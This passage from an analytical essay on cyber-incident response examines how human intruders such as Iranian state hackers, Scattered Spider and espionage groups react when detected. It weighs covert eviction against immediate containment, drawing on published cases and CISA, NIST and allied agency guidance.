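Cardiet mentions no retaliatory damage at Company F. The intruders sent a ransom note on 15 May and later asked for $8 million. The company didn't pay, and it reported losses of about $2 million from the disruption and the response. The intruders may have held back because they could leave with stolen data to sell. But Scattered Spider had also taken data from the organisation whose firewall rules it deleted. The two break-ins may have involved different people, since the group has no fixed membership.

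The contrast comes from one company's summary of allegations that prosecutors have not proved in court, so it is weak evidence about why intruders hold back. Destructive cases may also look more typical than they are, because many evictions like Company F's probably never become public. Details of that eviction came out because the FBI pursued a suspect.

### Albania

In July 2022, Iranian state hackers used ransomware to encrypt files on Albanian government networks. After defenders identified the ransomware and began to respond, the hackers deployed ZeroCleare, a program that wipes disks, according to *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), an advisory from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

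The wider timeline suggests that the hackers had planned a destructive attack well before anyone responded, even though this looks like a destructive exit. The dates below come from the advisory, Microsoft's investigation (2022) and *ROADSWEEP Ransomware*, a Mandiant analysis by Jenkins, Haeghebaert and colleagues (2022).

- **May 2021:** Hackers probably entered the network at this point, through a server that lacked a security update.
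- **October 2021 to May 2022:** Two groups copied emails.
- **June 2022:** The attackers set up a website and social media accounts under the name HomeLand Justice.
- **13 July:** Somebody edited the image that the attackers later put on victims' desktops.
- **15 July:** Somebody compiled the wiper, which means turning its source code into a program that can run. Microsoft dates the destructive attack to the same day.
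- **18 July:** Albania's government announced that it had temporarily closed online public services.
- **23–24 July:** An Iranian opposition movement had planned to hold a conference in Albania on these dates.

The attackers wanted to cause damage for political reasons. Their message attacked the Mujahedin-e Khalq, an Iranian opposition group with a large camp in Albania. Microsoft thinks Iran was probably retaliating for cyberattacks that it blamed on this group and Israel. Microsoft concluded that one team broke in and stole data, while another deployed the ransomware and the wiper. From the start, the second team's job seems to have been to destroy systems.

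Microsoft describes ransomware followed by a wiper as a common tactic of Iranian state hackers. The order of events in Albania is therefore much weaker evidence that the defenders' response triggered the wiper. Ransomware is hard to miss, so defenders will usually be responding before a wiper is used. If such groups followed ransomware with a wiper in 80 out of 100 operations, whatever the defenders did, and defenders always responded to the ransomware first, the wiper would follow the response in 80 operations without the response having caused its use in any of them.

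The wiper's file data give a compilation time of 13:26 on 15 July, but the advisory doesn't give the hour when the encryption started or when defenders responded, so it's unclear whether the attackers were reacting to the defenders. If they compiled the wiper before they launched the ransomware, they had probably planned to use both. If they compiled it afterwards, they may have been reacting, or they may have left the wiper until last. Attackers can also falsify a compilation time.

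The wiper was also partly reused. Microsoft found that it had the same licence key and disk driver as a wiper from a 2019 attack on a Middle Eastern energy company. Jenkins and colleagues found that earlier versions wiped only the system drive, while this one let the operator choose which drive to wipe. A programmer could have made that change weeks earlier or on the day.

The attackers may also have turned to the wiper because their ransomware had partly failed. It included a script to delete Windows' own backup copies and stop backup software, but the FBI and CISA found that a missing backslash kept the script from running. If the attackers saw that victims could still recover files, they might have wanted a more thorough tool, but the advisory doesn't show whether they knew about the mistake.

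An Albanian user uploaded a copy of the wiper to a public malware collection on 19 July, but in their early investigation Jenkins and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that it had played a part in the attack. The FBI later found stored fragments of screen images from the attackers' remote sessions that showed the attackers running the wiper. The connections continued for about eight hours, so whatever the defenders did at first left the attackers plenty of time.

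In September, Iranian hackers attacked Albania's government again with similar malware, soon after Albania publicly blamed Iran and cut diplomatic ties. The attack may have been retaliation for the accusation, but the advisory gives only the order of events. Iran's quarrel with Albania over the opposition group had not ended and could also explain the attack.

### The Akhter brothers

The link between cause and damage is much clearer in the case of Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers who worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies. According to the Justice Department's May 2026 press release *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, the company dismissed both of them in an online meeting on 18 February 2025. They immediately set out to harm the company and its government customers, and deleted about 96 databases.

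Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, reports that the company had closed Sohaib's account during the meeting but left Muneeb's open. Muneeb logged in and issued commands for 56 minutes. He blocked changes to some databases, deleted others, and destroyed logs and other evidence. The Justice Department says "several hours", perhaps because it counts more than one session.

Before the meeting, the brothers had misused their access to steal information. On 1 February, Sohaib looked up the password of someone who had filed a discrimination complaint with a federal agency, and passed it to Muneeb. Nothing in the Justice Department's account suggests that they deleted databases before their dismissal. If they had kept their jobs, they would probably have gone on stealing information.

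However, the company may not have noticed the theft. Information Age links the dismissals to the stolen password, but the Justice Department says the company had discovered Sohaib's earlier criminal conviction. If so, the brothers were reacting to losing their jobs, and perhaps to a fear that the theft would be discovered too. The indictment supports the second motive, alleging that they discussed cleaning out their house before a police search. The Justice Department also reports that somebody wiped both men's work laptops before the laptops were returned to the company.

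The brothers' behaviour fits the earlier decision model, in which an identified employee who is about to lose access gains almost nothing by leaving quietly or waiting. Even a slight desire for revenge would then have made destruction their most attractive choice.

Many dismissed employees would not make that choice. The Akhters were unusual in that both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to computer crimes, including conspiring to break into a government computer, and been sentenced to prison. Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud in April 2026, according to the Justice Department. A jury convicted Sohaib in May of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. He faced up to 21 years in prison, and the court set his sentencing for 9 September 2026.

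The contractor, Opexus, could have prevented most of the damage by closing both brothers' accounts before the meeting. It closed only Sohaib's, so his brother could still log in. Ars Technica's *Twin brothers wipe 96 gov't databases minutes after being fired* (2026) notes that US employers often close accounts first, although this is an unkind way to tell people they have lost their jobs. Opexus admitted to several mistakes in hiring and firing the brothers, CyberScoop reported.

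### Dead man's switches

An intruder can set up a dead man's switch, a program that regularly checks for a sign that the intruder still has access and does damage when the sign is missing. The intruder then doesn't have to decide anything when discovered. An employee could write one that checks each day whether their account still works. A criminal's could contact an outside server every few minutes, or delete a victim's files if it fails to send out stolen passwords.

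Containment can trigger a program that deletes files when it loses contact with an outside server. Suppose a responder unplugs an infected machine from the network. This would work against a human intruder at a keyboard, who could no longer send commands to the machine. But it also stops the program from reaching its server, and after a few failed attempts, the program starts to delete files.

In the decision model, faster containment made leaving the better choice for the intruder. Speed doesn't help in the same way against a switch that is already in place, because successful containment triggers the damage. Cutting off one machine may still protect its neighbours, since the program on it can no longer reach them. But if the intruder has put the program on every machine, disconnecting the whole network could trigger every copy at once.

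A switch is also risky for the intruder, because an ordinary network fault can set it off. If the chance of a long enough fault is 2% each week, the chance of an accidental trigger over ten weeks is about 18%. Such an accident would end a spy's operation that might otherwise have lasted a year. A resentful employee or a saboteur has less to lose, because they want the damage anyway.

An extortionist could use a switch to discourage eviction only if the victim knows about it, though a secret switch could still do damage once the intruder is evicted. After the extortionist announces it, defenders can look for it, copy the data elsewhere or shut machines down before disconnecting them. They may also suspect a bluff, since an extortionist can claim to have a switch without building one.

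Switching a machine off stops any program running on it but also erases evidence held in memory. Intruders can prepare for a shutdown too. In Albania, the attackers installed a script that launched their encryption program whenever a machine started. Jenkins and colleagues found that the program deleted itself after finishing, so the script would have mattered most on machines where something had interrupted the encryption. A responder who shut down such a machine to save its files, and later started it normally, could have restarted the encryption.

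This differed from a dead man's switch, which is triggered when the attackers lose access. But responders face a similar problem, because a sensible emergency measure can lead to more damage if they don't first find out what the intruder has installed. One way to avoid this is to start the machine from a separate, clean disk and copy the files from there.

### What makes destruction possible

Code Spaces, Scattered Spider's victim and the Akhters' employer tried to cut off the intruders but left some of their access working. Code Spaces changed passwords but missed the intruder's spare logins. Scattered Spider could still fight for control of the most powerful administrator role, and the Akhters still had Muneeb's account. In Albania, remote connections continued for hours.

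In every destructive case, the intruder still had some access, which it needed to destroy anything directly. The cases also show how easily defenders can miss part of an intruder's access. If an intruder has three hidden logins and defenders have an independent 80% chance of finding each one, they will find all three only about half the time. The rest of the time, they will have alerted the intruder and left it able to act.

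Intruders who still have access after defenders respond don't always destroy systems. Cardiet says Company F's security team "eventually" evicted its intruders, so they may have kept some access after the team stopped the ransomware, but they don't seem to have used it to destroy anything.

An intruder's access to backups affects how bad the damage is more than whether it happens. Code Spaces lost all its backups and closed, even though some of the live data survived. The deleted firewall rules caused disruption, but no account of that case describes a permanent loss of data. The Justice Department didn't say in its press release whether the federal agencies had other copies of the 96 databases. Surviving copies would have reduced the harm, but the brothers might have deleted the originals anyway.

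Backups may restrain an intruder who wants leverage, since a threat to delete data is weak if the victim can restore it. They will do less to restrain an intruder who is angry or mainly wants to cause disruption, because even a victim with perfect backups may need days to restore its systems.

The Akhters probably wanted revenge, and Iran wanted to punish Albania. But the other two cases show that an intruder can destroy systems without setting out to punish anyone. Scattered Spider wanted money and seems to have broken things to slow down the people removing it. The Code Spaces intruder also began by asking for money, but destroyed the business within 12 hours.

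## When does a noticed intruder leave, and when does it come back?

In the best-documented espionage cases, spies who learned they had been discovered did little visible damage. Some erased their own tools and disappeared. Others fought to keep their access, or lost it and found another way in. Three groups left soon after security companies exposed their whole operations, but exposure doesn't always make intruders leave. The Russian officers who broke into the Democratic Party's networks, for example, kept a tool running there for about four months after the DNC announced the break-in.

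### Spies who shut down their operations

In October 2011, the security firm Symantec published the first details of Duqu, a program for stealing information. Two days later, Duqu's operators wiped the servers they used to control it, according to iTnews' *Evidence wiped from Duqu command servers*. Most were machines they had hijacked in countries such as India, Vietnam and Germany.

Kaspersky's *The Mystery of Duqu* describes what the security company found on two of the servers. On the Vietnamese server, the log folder was almost empty, and the disk space that should have held deleted files contained only zeroes. On the German server, the operators restarted the machine after wiping it and logged in again to check their work. They still missed fragments of old login records, which showed that somebody had logged in to the Vietnamese server from the same address in July and on the day of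 the clean-up.

The operators were probably reacting to Symantec's report. Kaspersky's graph of deletions on the Vietnamese server had notable spikes on only five days in 2011, so a clean-up two days after the report is unlikely to be a coincidence. They also wiped servers they had used as long ago as 2009. If they cleaned up routinely, they would have wiped those servers earlier. They wiped the most interesting server, in India, only hours before its hosting company agreed to copy it for investigators.

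Flame, another large spying program, became public in 2012. Its operators soon sent infected computers a command to remove it, according to The Register's *Flame gets suicide command* (2012). The command installed a file that deleted Flame and overwrote the disk space with random characters. Symantec caught the command on honeypots. The operators took a risk by connecting to control servers that investigators might have been watching. Symantec's Vikram Thakur said they "threw caution to the wind", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Attackers try to wipe Flame virus from infected computers* (2012).

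But the intruders had prepared the removal file before the publicity. Its latest version dated from 9 May, weeks before they sent it, IT World Canada reported. The publicity probably prompted them to send the file, but it probably wasn't why they made it. They may have wanted it ready in case they were exposed, or they may have learned that researchers were getting close.

Careto, a group that had spied on governments, diplomats and researchers, left the quickest. Kaspersky counted more than 380 victims over at least five years. Kaspersky researcher Costin Raiu said the operators shut everything down within about four hours after the company published a preview of its findings.

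A public report is a bigger threat to a spy than discovery by one victim. If one victim finds a spy and keeps quiet, the spy loses one source of information, but every victim can learn from a public report what to look for. The report may also lead investigators to the control servers and then to the people who run them. Leaving protected the spies' anonymity, which is part of the value of leaving in the decision model.

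Intruders who leave may come back. Roel Schouwenberg of Kaspersky thought part of the Duqu operation had closed but a new one might be under way, according to CIO's *Duqu hackers scrub evidence from command servers, shut down spying op*. Raiu said Careto's operators could come back quickly and easily. Kaspersky's *Careto is back* reported new activity by the group after ten years of silence, though the group may have been active for some of that time without researchers seeing it.

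### The code that the SolarWinds intruders removed

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program organisations use to manage their networks. In 2020, intruders hid a backdoor called SUNBURST in Orion updates that went to nearly 18,000 customers. SolarWinds says the intruders removed the code from its systems in June 2020 and had not been detected. The backdoor became public only in December, so the intruders seem to have left for reasons unrelated to being discovered.

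However, the intruders may have read about a government agency's warning in stolen SolarWinds emails. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds over its claims about its security. In its *Amended Complaint* (2024), the SEC alleges that an agency testing Orion told the company in June 2020 that the software was contacting websites for no known reason. SolarWinds investigated but did not find the cause. The SEC also alleges that the intruders copied about seven million emails from more than 70 employees, including security staff, between December 2019 and December 2020.

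Both events happened in June, and the removal may have come first. The intruders also had an ordinary reason to stop, because they had a way into thousands of networks and carried out further attacks on only about 100 of the organisations. Another infected update would have given investigators one more chance to find the code and added victims that the intruders probably didn't need.

Removing the code stopped new infections but didn't end the intrusion. The backdoors that customers had already installed remained, and the SEC alleges that the intruders kept entering SolarWinds' own network until about November.

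### The fight over the State Department's email

In November 2014, Russian hackers and US government defenders fought for about 24 hours over the State Department's unclassified computer system, according to a Washington Post account reproduced in the Atlantic Council's *It Took ‘Hand to Hand’ Cyber Combat*. Whenever the defenders cut the link between the hackers' malware and its control server, the hackers set up a new one.

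Richard Ledgett, then deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), said that intruders normally fled when defenders found them, and that the Russian hackers his agency faced in 2014 were the first to stay and fight. Defense One's *Once Stealthy, Russian Hackers Now Go Toe to Toe with US Defenders* (2017) reports that NSA hackers and other intelligence sources were watching the intruders prepare. The agency eventually expelled them. Nextgov's *NSA Engaged in Massive Battle with Russian Hackers in 2014* (2017) reports that Ledgett at first dated the fight to late 2015, and that the NSA later confirmed he had the date wrong.

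Kevin Mandia, the head of the security firm FireEye, noticed a similar change. In about August 2014, his company investigated a break-in at a US agency that he didn't name. He said the Russian hackers knew the investigators were watching but didn't leave. He also said that Russian hackers began spending less time erasing their traces around then. Both changes would make sense if the hackers had come to care less about staying anonymous. But Ledgett and Mandia described their impressions of what was normal, and neither gave figures.

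It's unclear how completely the NSA removed the State Department intruders. Three months after the department acknowledged the breach, investigators still saw signs of them on its computers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in HSToday's *Months Later, Hackers Still Inside State Department’s Network*. Investigators had repeatedly scanned the network and taken some systems offline. Each time they blocked one of the hackers' tools, the hackers altered it slightly and tried again. Either the final expulsion came long after the 24-hour fight, or the hackers had kept or regained some access.

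### One think tank, three break-ins

The security firm Volexity dealt with three break-ins by one group at a US think tank in late 2019 and 2020. Bloomberg's *Hacking Spree by Suspected Russians Included U.S. Think Tank* describes how the group first used several backdoors and went undetected for years. After defenders removed it, the group came back through a flaw in the think tank's Microsoft Exchange email server. They removed it again, and it returned in mid-2020 through Orion.

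The group wanted the emails of particular people, so another victim would not have been a good substitute. It also worked hard to get them. Near the end of the second break-in, it bypassed the multi-factor authentication on a user's mailbox, according to Help Net Security's *SolarWinds hackers’ capabilities include bypassing MFA*.

The group used a new route each time, which suggests that the evictions had worked, since a group with a hidden login would have had less need to break in again. But each eviction kept the group out of the think tank only temporarily. The third route was also very hard to block, because the backdoor arrived in a genuine update from a supplier.

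Horák and colleagues' argument against immediate eviction applies here, because the group started again undetected and may have learned from each removal. But leaving it in place would have let it keep reading the emails. The accounts don't show how much it stole in each period, so we can't tell whether the evictions reduced the total.

### Barracuda's email gateways

The clearest record of spies reacting to an attempted eviction comes from Barracuda, a company whose email gateways screen organisations' messages for threats. *Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Vulnerability* (Larsen, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023), an investigation by Mandiant, attributes the break-ins to a group that it believes was spying for China. Barracuda gave the investigators data from all its devices, so they could follow the group across many victims at once. The main events were these:

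- **October 2022:** The group began sending emails with attachments that gave it control of the gateways.
- **19 May 2023:** Barracuda discovered the group's activity.
- **20–21 May:** Barracuda fixed the flaw and began sending out further patches to remove the group from infected devices.
- **21–22 May:** The group altered two of its three main backdoors so that the patches would not remove them.
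- **22–24 May:** The group worked intensively on victims in at least 16 countries.
- **23 May:** Barracuda announced the break-ins publicly.
- **30 May:** Mandiant first saw a new backdoor, Depthcharge.
- **6 June:** Barracuda repeated its advice to isolate and replace infected devices.

The group changed its backdoors before Barracuda's public announcement, so it was probably reacting to the patches meant to evict it. Barracuda had to send those patches to infected devices, where the group could see them.

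Barracuda and Mandiant saw no successful use of the original flaw after it was patched, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The patch kept out new intruders but did not remove the group, which was already inside. The campaign's most intense activity was a second wave in early June, according to The Record.

The group saved its strongest efforts for a few victims. TechTarget reports that it installed Skipjack, the most common of the new backdoors, on about 5.8% of the compromised devices, mainly at government and technology organisations. It installed Depthcharge on 2.64%, according to SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Was Prepared for Remediation Efforts in Barracuda ESG Zero-Day Attack*. Mandiant concluded that the group had expected a clean-up and prepared Depthcharge for it. A spy may therefore decide victim by victim whether to stay, trying to keep access to a ministry but giving up access to a small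 company.

### How can defenders tell that a spy has gone?

Barracuda went from patching devices to replacing them. Rapid7's *Total Compromise of Physical Barracuda ESG Appliances* (2023) infers that the malware was probably embedded so deeply that even wiping a device might not remove it. Replacing a device removes anything hidden in it, but not an intruder who has already moved into the network behind it. Mandiant had seen this group move into victims' networks, and advised victims to search those networks as well.

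An intruder who has left and one who has gone quiet look much the same. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an intruder still has a hidden way in after a clean-up, and defenders then watch the network for a month and see nothing. If their monitoring would catch an active intruder 80% of the time, the chance that the intruder is still there falls to about 8%. If the intruder is lying low and they would catch it only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 28%.

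Defenders can also wrongly assume that intruders are gone once one of their communication channels is closed. In December 2020, security companies and their partners took over the internet domain that the SUNBURST backdoor contacted first. This stopped the backdoor from receiving new instructions through that domain, but didn't affect networks where the intruders had already switched to another server.

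Watching the intruders themselves can give better evidence that they have lost access. The NSA could see the State Department's intruders preparing their next moves, and an agency with that kind of view might also see them complain that they had been locked out. Few victims have such a source. A spy's attempt to break in again, as with the think tank, also weakly suggests that the last clean-up worked, though an intruder that still has access might do the same to add a spare route.

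Defenders can try to close every known way in at once, but they can't prove that they found them all. When an organisation announces that it has evicted an intruder, it usually means that it has removed everything it found and has seen nothing since. The claim is more credible if the organisation also replaced equipment and passwords that the intruder could have compromised, and kept looking for longer than the intruder was likely to wait before returning.

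### Why spies seldom destroy

A spy who leaves a network quietly may find the same weaknesses there a year later. By wiping the network, the spy gives up the chance to return, because the victim would have to rebuild its systems and would probably spend more on security afterwards. Rebuilding could also remove hidden backdoors that an ordinary clean-up would have missed.

Wiping a network also attracts investigators, who may find a tool that the spy is still using against other victims. Microsoft concluded that the SolarWinds intruders considered their backdoor too valuable to lose, so they kept it separate from the tools they used later in an attack. That way, defenders who found the later tools might not find the backdoor.

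Governments also generally tolerate spying more than sabotage. A government that finds foreign hackers reading its email may expel some diplomats, but it may respond much more strongly if the hackers shut down a ministry. Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran after the attack on its government networks. Few intelligence agencies would want their officers to risk such a response on their own initiative out of annoyance at losing access.

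These reasons could disappear. In a war, a government might no longer fear escalation, and access to an enemy's network may be more useful for attack than for spying. A spy also has less to protect if investigators have already published its tools and identity. The spy may not even make the decision, since another team can use the same access to destroy systems, as happened in Albania.

A spy can also do harm by publishing what it has stolen, and eviction can't prevent this because it needs no access to the victim's network. Such publication seems to be rare. In 2017, Mandia estimated that the Russian government had posted far less than one in ten thousand of the emails it had stolen. But a spy that has lost its access and anonymity has less reason to keep the material secret.

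### Why quiet exits are hard to count

A spy who withdraws successfully may leave no evidence to report. Most people whose computers received Flame's removal command would not have noticed it, and the public knows about it largely because Symantec was running honeypots. Researchers could date the Duqu clean-up because they were already trying to get hold of the servers. If a spy deletes their tools after reading one email expressing concern, the victim may conclude that the alert was a false alarm.

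Victims also have reasons to keep quiet. A government may not want to reveal how it found a spy, and a company may not want its customers to know it was breached. Ledgett spoke publicly about the State Department fight more than two years later, and even then he did not name the department or Russia.

Fights to keep access are much easier to see than quiet exits, so they probably make up too large a share of the known cases. Suppose victims notice 100 spies, of whom 75 leave quietly and 25 fight to stay. If the public learns of 4% of the exits and 60% of the fights, it will hear about three exits and 15 fights. Fighting will seem five times as common as leaving, when it is actually a third as common.

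## Should defenders hide that they have noticed?

Defenders who find an intruder can act at once, which will probably reveal that they have noticed, or stay quiet while they work out how far it has got. Official guidance tends to favour secrecy against patient spies and speed against ransomware. Hiding helps mainly by giving defenders time to find all of the intruder's access, so it is less useful when the intruder needs only hours to do damage.

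### How intruders find out

Many tip-offs come from the defenders' own work. When security software blocks a malicious program, the program stops contacting the intruder's server, and when an administrator resets a stolen password, the intruder's next login fails. Barracuda's patches probably tipped off the spies in its email gateways, who began altering their backdoors within about a day.

Investigators can also give themselves away outside the network. An intruder usually directs malware from a server they control, and can read that server's logs. *US-CERT’s do’s-and-don’ts for after the cyber hack* (Dissent, 2015) quotes an official at US-CERT, a US government response team, who had seen staff at hacked agencies send test messages to suspicious servers, look up the servers' addresses or visit them in a browser. If the intruder uses a different web address for each victim, a single visit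 shows which victim is investigating.

CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), a manual for US federal civilian agencies, warns against uploading a malware sample to a public analysis service, where the intruder may find it, and against emailing people whose machines may be infected, since the intruder could be reading their mail. Public reports are harder for a victim to control. The operators of Duqu, Flame and Careto all began shutting down soon after security companies exposed them.

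Some intruders read what the responders write to each other. According to the FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory updated in July 2025, members of that group often search a victim's Slack, Microsoft Teams and email for any mention of the intrusion. They also frequently join conference calls about the response, probably to learn how the security team is hunting them and to prepare new ways in. They sometimes create new accounts in the victim's network and support them with fake social media profiles.

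Microsoft (2022) observed the same habit in Lapsus$, a group that steals and deletes data without using ransomware. After copying what it wanted, the group often deleted a victim's systems. Microsoft saw it do this to trigger the victim's crisis response, and then join the crisis calls. Microsoft thinks the calls showed the group how much the victim knew and gave it a place to make its demands. By then the victim had nothing to gain from pretending not to have noticed, but it still had reason to hide its plans.

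A message between responders is much stronger evidence of detection than a failed login. In the earlier example, one forced password reset raised the intruder's suspicion that defenders had noticed it from 5% to 24%. Suppose instead that the intruder searches the company's chat for talk of an intrusion, and that it would find some in 60% of cases in which defenders had noticed it and 0.1% of cases in which they hadn't. Finding one such message would raise its suspicion from 5% to about 97%. Finding nothing would lower its suspicion to about 2%, so responders who talk only by phone may leave this intruder more confident that it hasn't been noticed.

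### The case for secrecy

In the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US warn that tipping off an intruder can lead it to hide its tracks or do more damage, for example by setting off ransomware. They advise responders to collect evidence first and then choose countermeasures that won't alert the intruder.

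Their list of common mistakes includes two steps many administrators would take first. One is blocking the intruder's servers. Servers are cheap, so the intruder can switch to new ones, and defenders who were watching the old connection can no longer see what the intruder is doing. The other is resetting passwords too early. The intruder probably has several, and may control the whole Active Directory. It can then use other accounts, create new ones or forge the digital tickets that Windows networks use to check users' identities.

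The agencies also warn against blocking one address after another without finding out what the malicious program is or how it got in. Each time the State Department's defenders blocked a tool used by the Russian hackers in their email system, the hackers altered it slightly and tried again.

Early action can also erase the evidence held in a machine's memory, which might have led responders to the intruder's other ways in.

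These agencies still advise organisations to patch known flaws in internet-facing devices immediately, starting with the one the intruder came through, even though the intruder could notice that too.

### How a coordinated eviction works

In a coordinated eviction, defenders remove all of an intruder's access in one planned operation, so that it learns of its discovery too late to do much about it. The five-nation advisory and CISA's playbooks together suggest roughly these steps:

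1. Responders switch to phones and other channels outside the compromised network.
2. They copy logs, memory and malicious files before anything overwrites them.
3. They map the intruder's accounts, backdoors, infected machines and control servers. Each discovery gives them something new to search for, and they repeat the search until it turns up nothing more.
4. Meanwhile, they limit the damage quietly, for example by reducing a stolen account's privileges instead of closing it.
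5. They list every account and machine that they have to deal with, prepare clean replacements and agree on the order of work.
6. They isolate the infected machines, close the accounts, block the control servers and replace passwords and keys.
7. They watch for the intruder's return. If they find it again, they contain it and go back to mapping.

Defenders can never cut an intruder off quite instantly. On Windows networks, for example, the password of an account called krbtgt protects the tickets that identify users, and an intruder who has stolen it can forge tickets. The system stores the account's last two passwords, so defenders have to reset the password twice, and the first reset has to reach every copy of the directory before they start the second. An intruder who is still connected could react during the wait, so it makes sense to cut the network's outside connections first.

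Quiet measures, such as reducing an account's privileges, may also alert the intruder. Someone who suddenly loses access to a server may guess why. But reducing privileges is still less conspicuous than closing the account, and an intruder may blame a single refusal on routine maintenance.

### The case for acting at once

CISA's *#StopRansomware Guide*, last substantially revised in 2023, tells ransomware victims to start by working out which systems are affected and isolating them immediately. If several parts of the network seem to be affected, it advises taking the network offline at the switches, the devices that connect its machines, because staff may not have time to disconnect machines individually. It recommends turning machines off only if staff can't disconnect them, because shutting them down erases the evidence in memory.

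CISA wants defenders to hide their intentions until they act. It warns that intruders may monitor a victim's activity and messages, so it tells staff to coordinate the isolation by phone or another separate channel. An intruder who learns of the plan could spread to more machines to keep access, or run ransomware widely before the network goes down. This secrecy needs to last only until the people who will isolate the systems are ready.

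In 2015 a reader of Dissent's blog, a former emergency responder, put the case for speed more bluntly. The reader compared US-CERT's advice to telling somebody with a small stove fire to let it burn for eight hours until the fire department arrives, so that investigators can see how it started. The reader added that the victim, not the consultants, suffers the damage. Dissent sympathised, but had seen organisations respond in ways that made it impossible to find out whose data the intruder had reached. The comparison suits ransomware better than spying, because a spy who notices the response can move to another part of the network, and a fire can't react in that way.

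Responders at the security firm CrowdStrike also think victims can preserve too much evidence. Investigators mainly use it to understand the intrusion, and it rarely ends up in a criminal case, so they probably don't need a full copy of every machine the intruder may have touched. The firm advises victims to focus on containment measures that disrupt the intruder immediately.

### Spies, extortionists and the cases in between

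The five-nation advisory and the ransomware guide conflict less than they seem to. Both warn that carelessly tipping off intruders can lead to ransomware. Both also put password resets late in the response, and in CISA's ransomware checklist the resets come after staff have cleaned and rebuilt the whole environment.

The five nations' guidance and CISA's ransomware checklist differ mainly in how long defenders should wait, because they deal with different stages of an intrusion. The five nations' agencies wrote for organisations that are still investigating and may not know how much the intruder controls. CISA's checklist is for victims of ransomware, whose files the intruder may already be encrypting. Once encryption has begun, the intruder expects the victim to notice, and can encrypt more files with every minute the victim waits. CISA makes the same distinction in its playbooks, noting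 that containing a skilled intruder whose malware runs only in memory requires a different approach from containing ransomware.

The decision is hardest before anything has been encrypted, when defenders don't yet know what kind of intruder they have. Hospital A in Ireland was in this position. It acted before it knew the full extent of the intrusion, and it escaped encryption.

Whether to stay hidden depends partly on what the intruder is doing. CISA's ransomware checklist lists warning signs such as tampering with backups, tools for stealing passwords and unusually large transfers of data out of the network. An intruder who is deleting backups has probably almost finished preparing, so defenders would gain little from another week of mapping the intrusion. An intruder who has read the same official's email for months and touched nothing else is more likely to be a spy, and a few more days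 of watching may add little to the loss.

### The cost of watching

While defenders watch, an intruder can keep doing damage, even without realising they are there. Spies keep reading, and extortionists keep copying files that can't be recovered by evicting them later. The FBI reports that Scattered Spider often looks for a victim's access to Snowflake, a cloud data service, and immediately runs thousands of queries to copy large amounts of data. If responders spent a week mapping this group's access, the theft could easily be complete before they finished. Secureworks found that some ransomware crews take less than five hours from entry to encryption.

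The trade-off depends on how much defenders learn by waiting and how likely the intruder is to act first. Take the earlier example of an intruder with three hidden logins, in which defenders who act today have about a 51% chance of having found them all. Suppose a week of quiet searching raises the chance of finding each login from 80% to 95%, and so the chance of finding all three to 86%. But on each day of that week, the intruder may finish its attack or notice the search. With invented figures for that daily risk, the chances of a complete eviction before either happens are these:

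| Intruder | Daily risk | Cut off today | Watch for a week first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient spy | 2% | 51% | **74%** |
| Ransomware crew | 30% | **51%** | 7% |

In this example, watching is better whenever the daily risk is below about 7%. The calculation treats every incomplete eviction as equally bad, so it understates the benefit of acting fast against a ransomware crew, which may reach far fewer machines after losing two of its three logins. A spy with one login left, however, can often keep reading and now knows that somebody is looking for them.

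Secrecy matters here only because it gives defenders time to search. Defenders who already knew about all three logins would gain nothing by waiting. Code Spaces didn't know about the intruder's spare logins when it changed its passwords, so it left them in place. An organisation that keeps good records of its accounts and machines before any intrusion may not need to watch the intruder for as long.

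In Microsoft's own, much smaller encounter with Lapsus$, its team was already investigating a compromised account when the group publicly claimed to have broken in and copied some of the company's source code. Microsoft then stepped up its response and interrupted the group mid-operation, which it believes limited the damage. It had found only one compromised account, with limited access, so it had little of the intrusion left to map. Microsoft doesn't say whether it had left the account open on purpose, or whether closing it sooner would have protected the source code.

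### What the agencies advise now

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, leaves the choice to each organisation. The agency advises responders to balance the need for a quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. The factors it suggests for ranking incidents would also help with this choice. They include the stage the intruder has reached, the kind of intruder, and how easily the victim could recover.

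NIST is warier of sandboxing, in which defenders redirect an intruder to an isolated system to study what they do. It tells defenders to consult their legal department first, and warns that the intruder could use the delay to gain more privileges or break into other systems. CISA reserves the technique for advanced security teams.

NIST also suggests that organisations consider letting their security software quarantine malware or isolate infected machines automatically. This takes the decision about secrecy away from the responders, since the intruder may see the effect before anyone has read the alert. But if automatic blocking is routine, each block could be less likely to tell the intruder that the defenders have noticed.

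The official advice is still to avoid letting spies know they have been noticed. In August, CISA (2025) and its US and foreign partners released an advisory about Chinese state hackers who keep long-term access to critical infrastructure, based on investigations up to July 2025. The agencies advise organisations to work out the full extent of the hackers' access before taking any visible action, because this gives organisations the best chance of removing them completely.

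In 2025 CISA released the free Eviction Strategies Tool to help responders plan how to remove an intruder. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, developed it under contract. Responders enter what they know of the intruder's actions, and the tool matches these to a database of more than 100 countermeasures to build a plan within minutes. CISA's Jermaine Roebuck said organisations had struggled for years to identify the right steps and the "correct sequencing". CISA's *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* calls the need to understand these steps clearly a critical gap. The tool should shorten the planning, but responders still have to map the intruder's access themselves, because a plan covers only the access they have found.

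### What the advice rests on

The advice for both approaches rests on practitioners' experience. The agencies don't seem to cite any study that compares victims who hid their discovery with victims who acted at once, though one might exist elsewhere. CISA bases its ransomware guide on the "operational insight" of four US organisations. In CISA's press release on the five nations' advisory, the head of Australia's cybersecurity agency said the advisory reflected "our collective global experience and lessons learned". NIST's reference list consists of government guidance and one law.

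Individual cases support both hiding detection and responding openly. Barracuda's patches reached infected devices before it had a way to remove the spies completely, and the spies used the time to adapt. Hospital A's visible response seems to have worked. Neither case shows what would have happened under the other approach. Barracuda would also have left its customers exposed if it had kept the flaw secret while it prepared.

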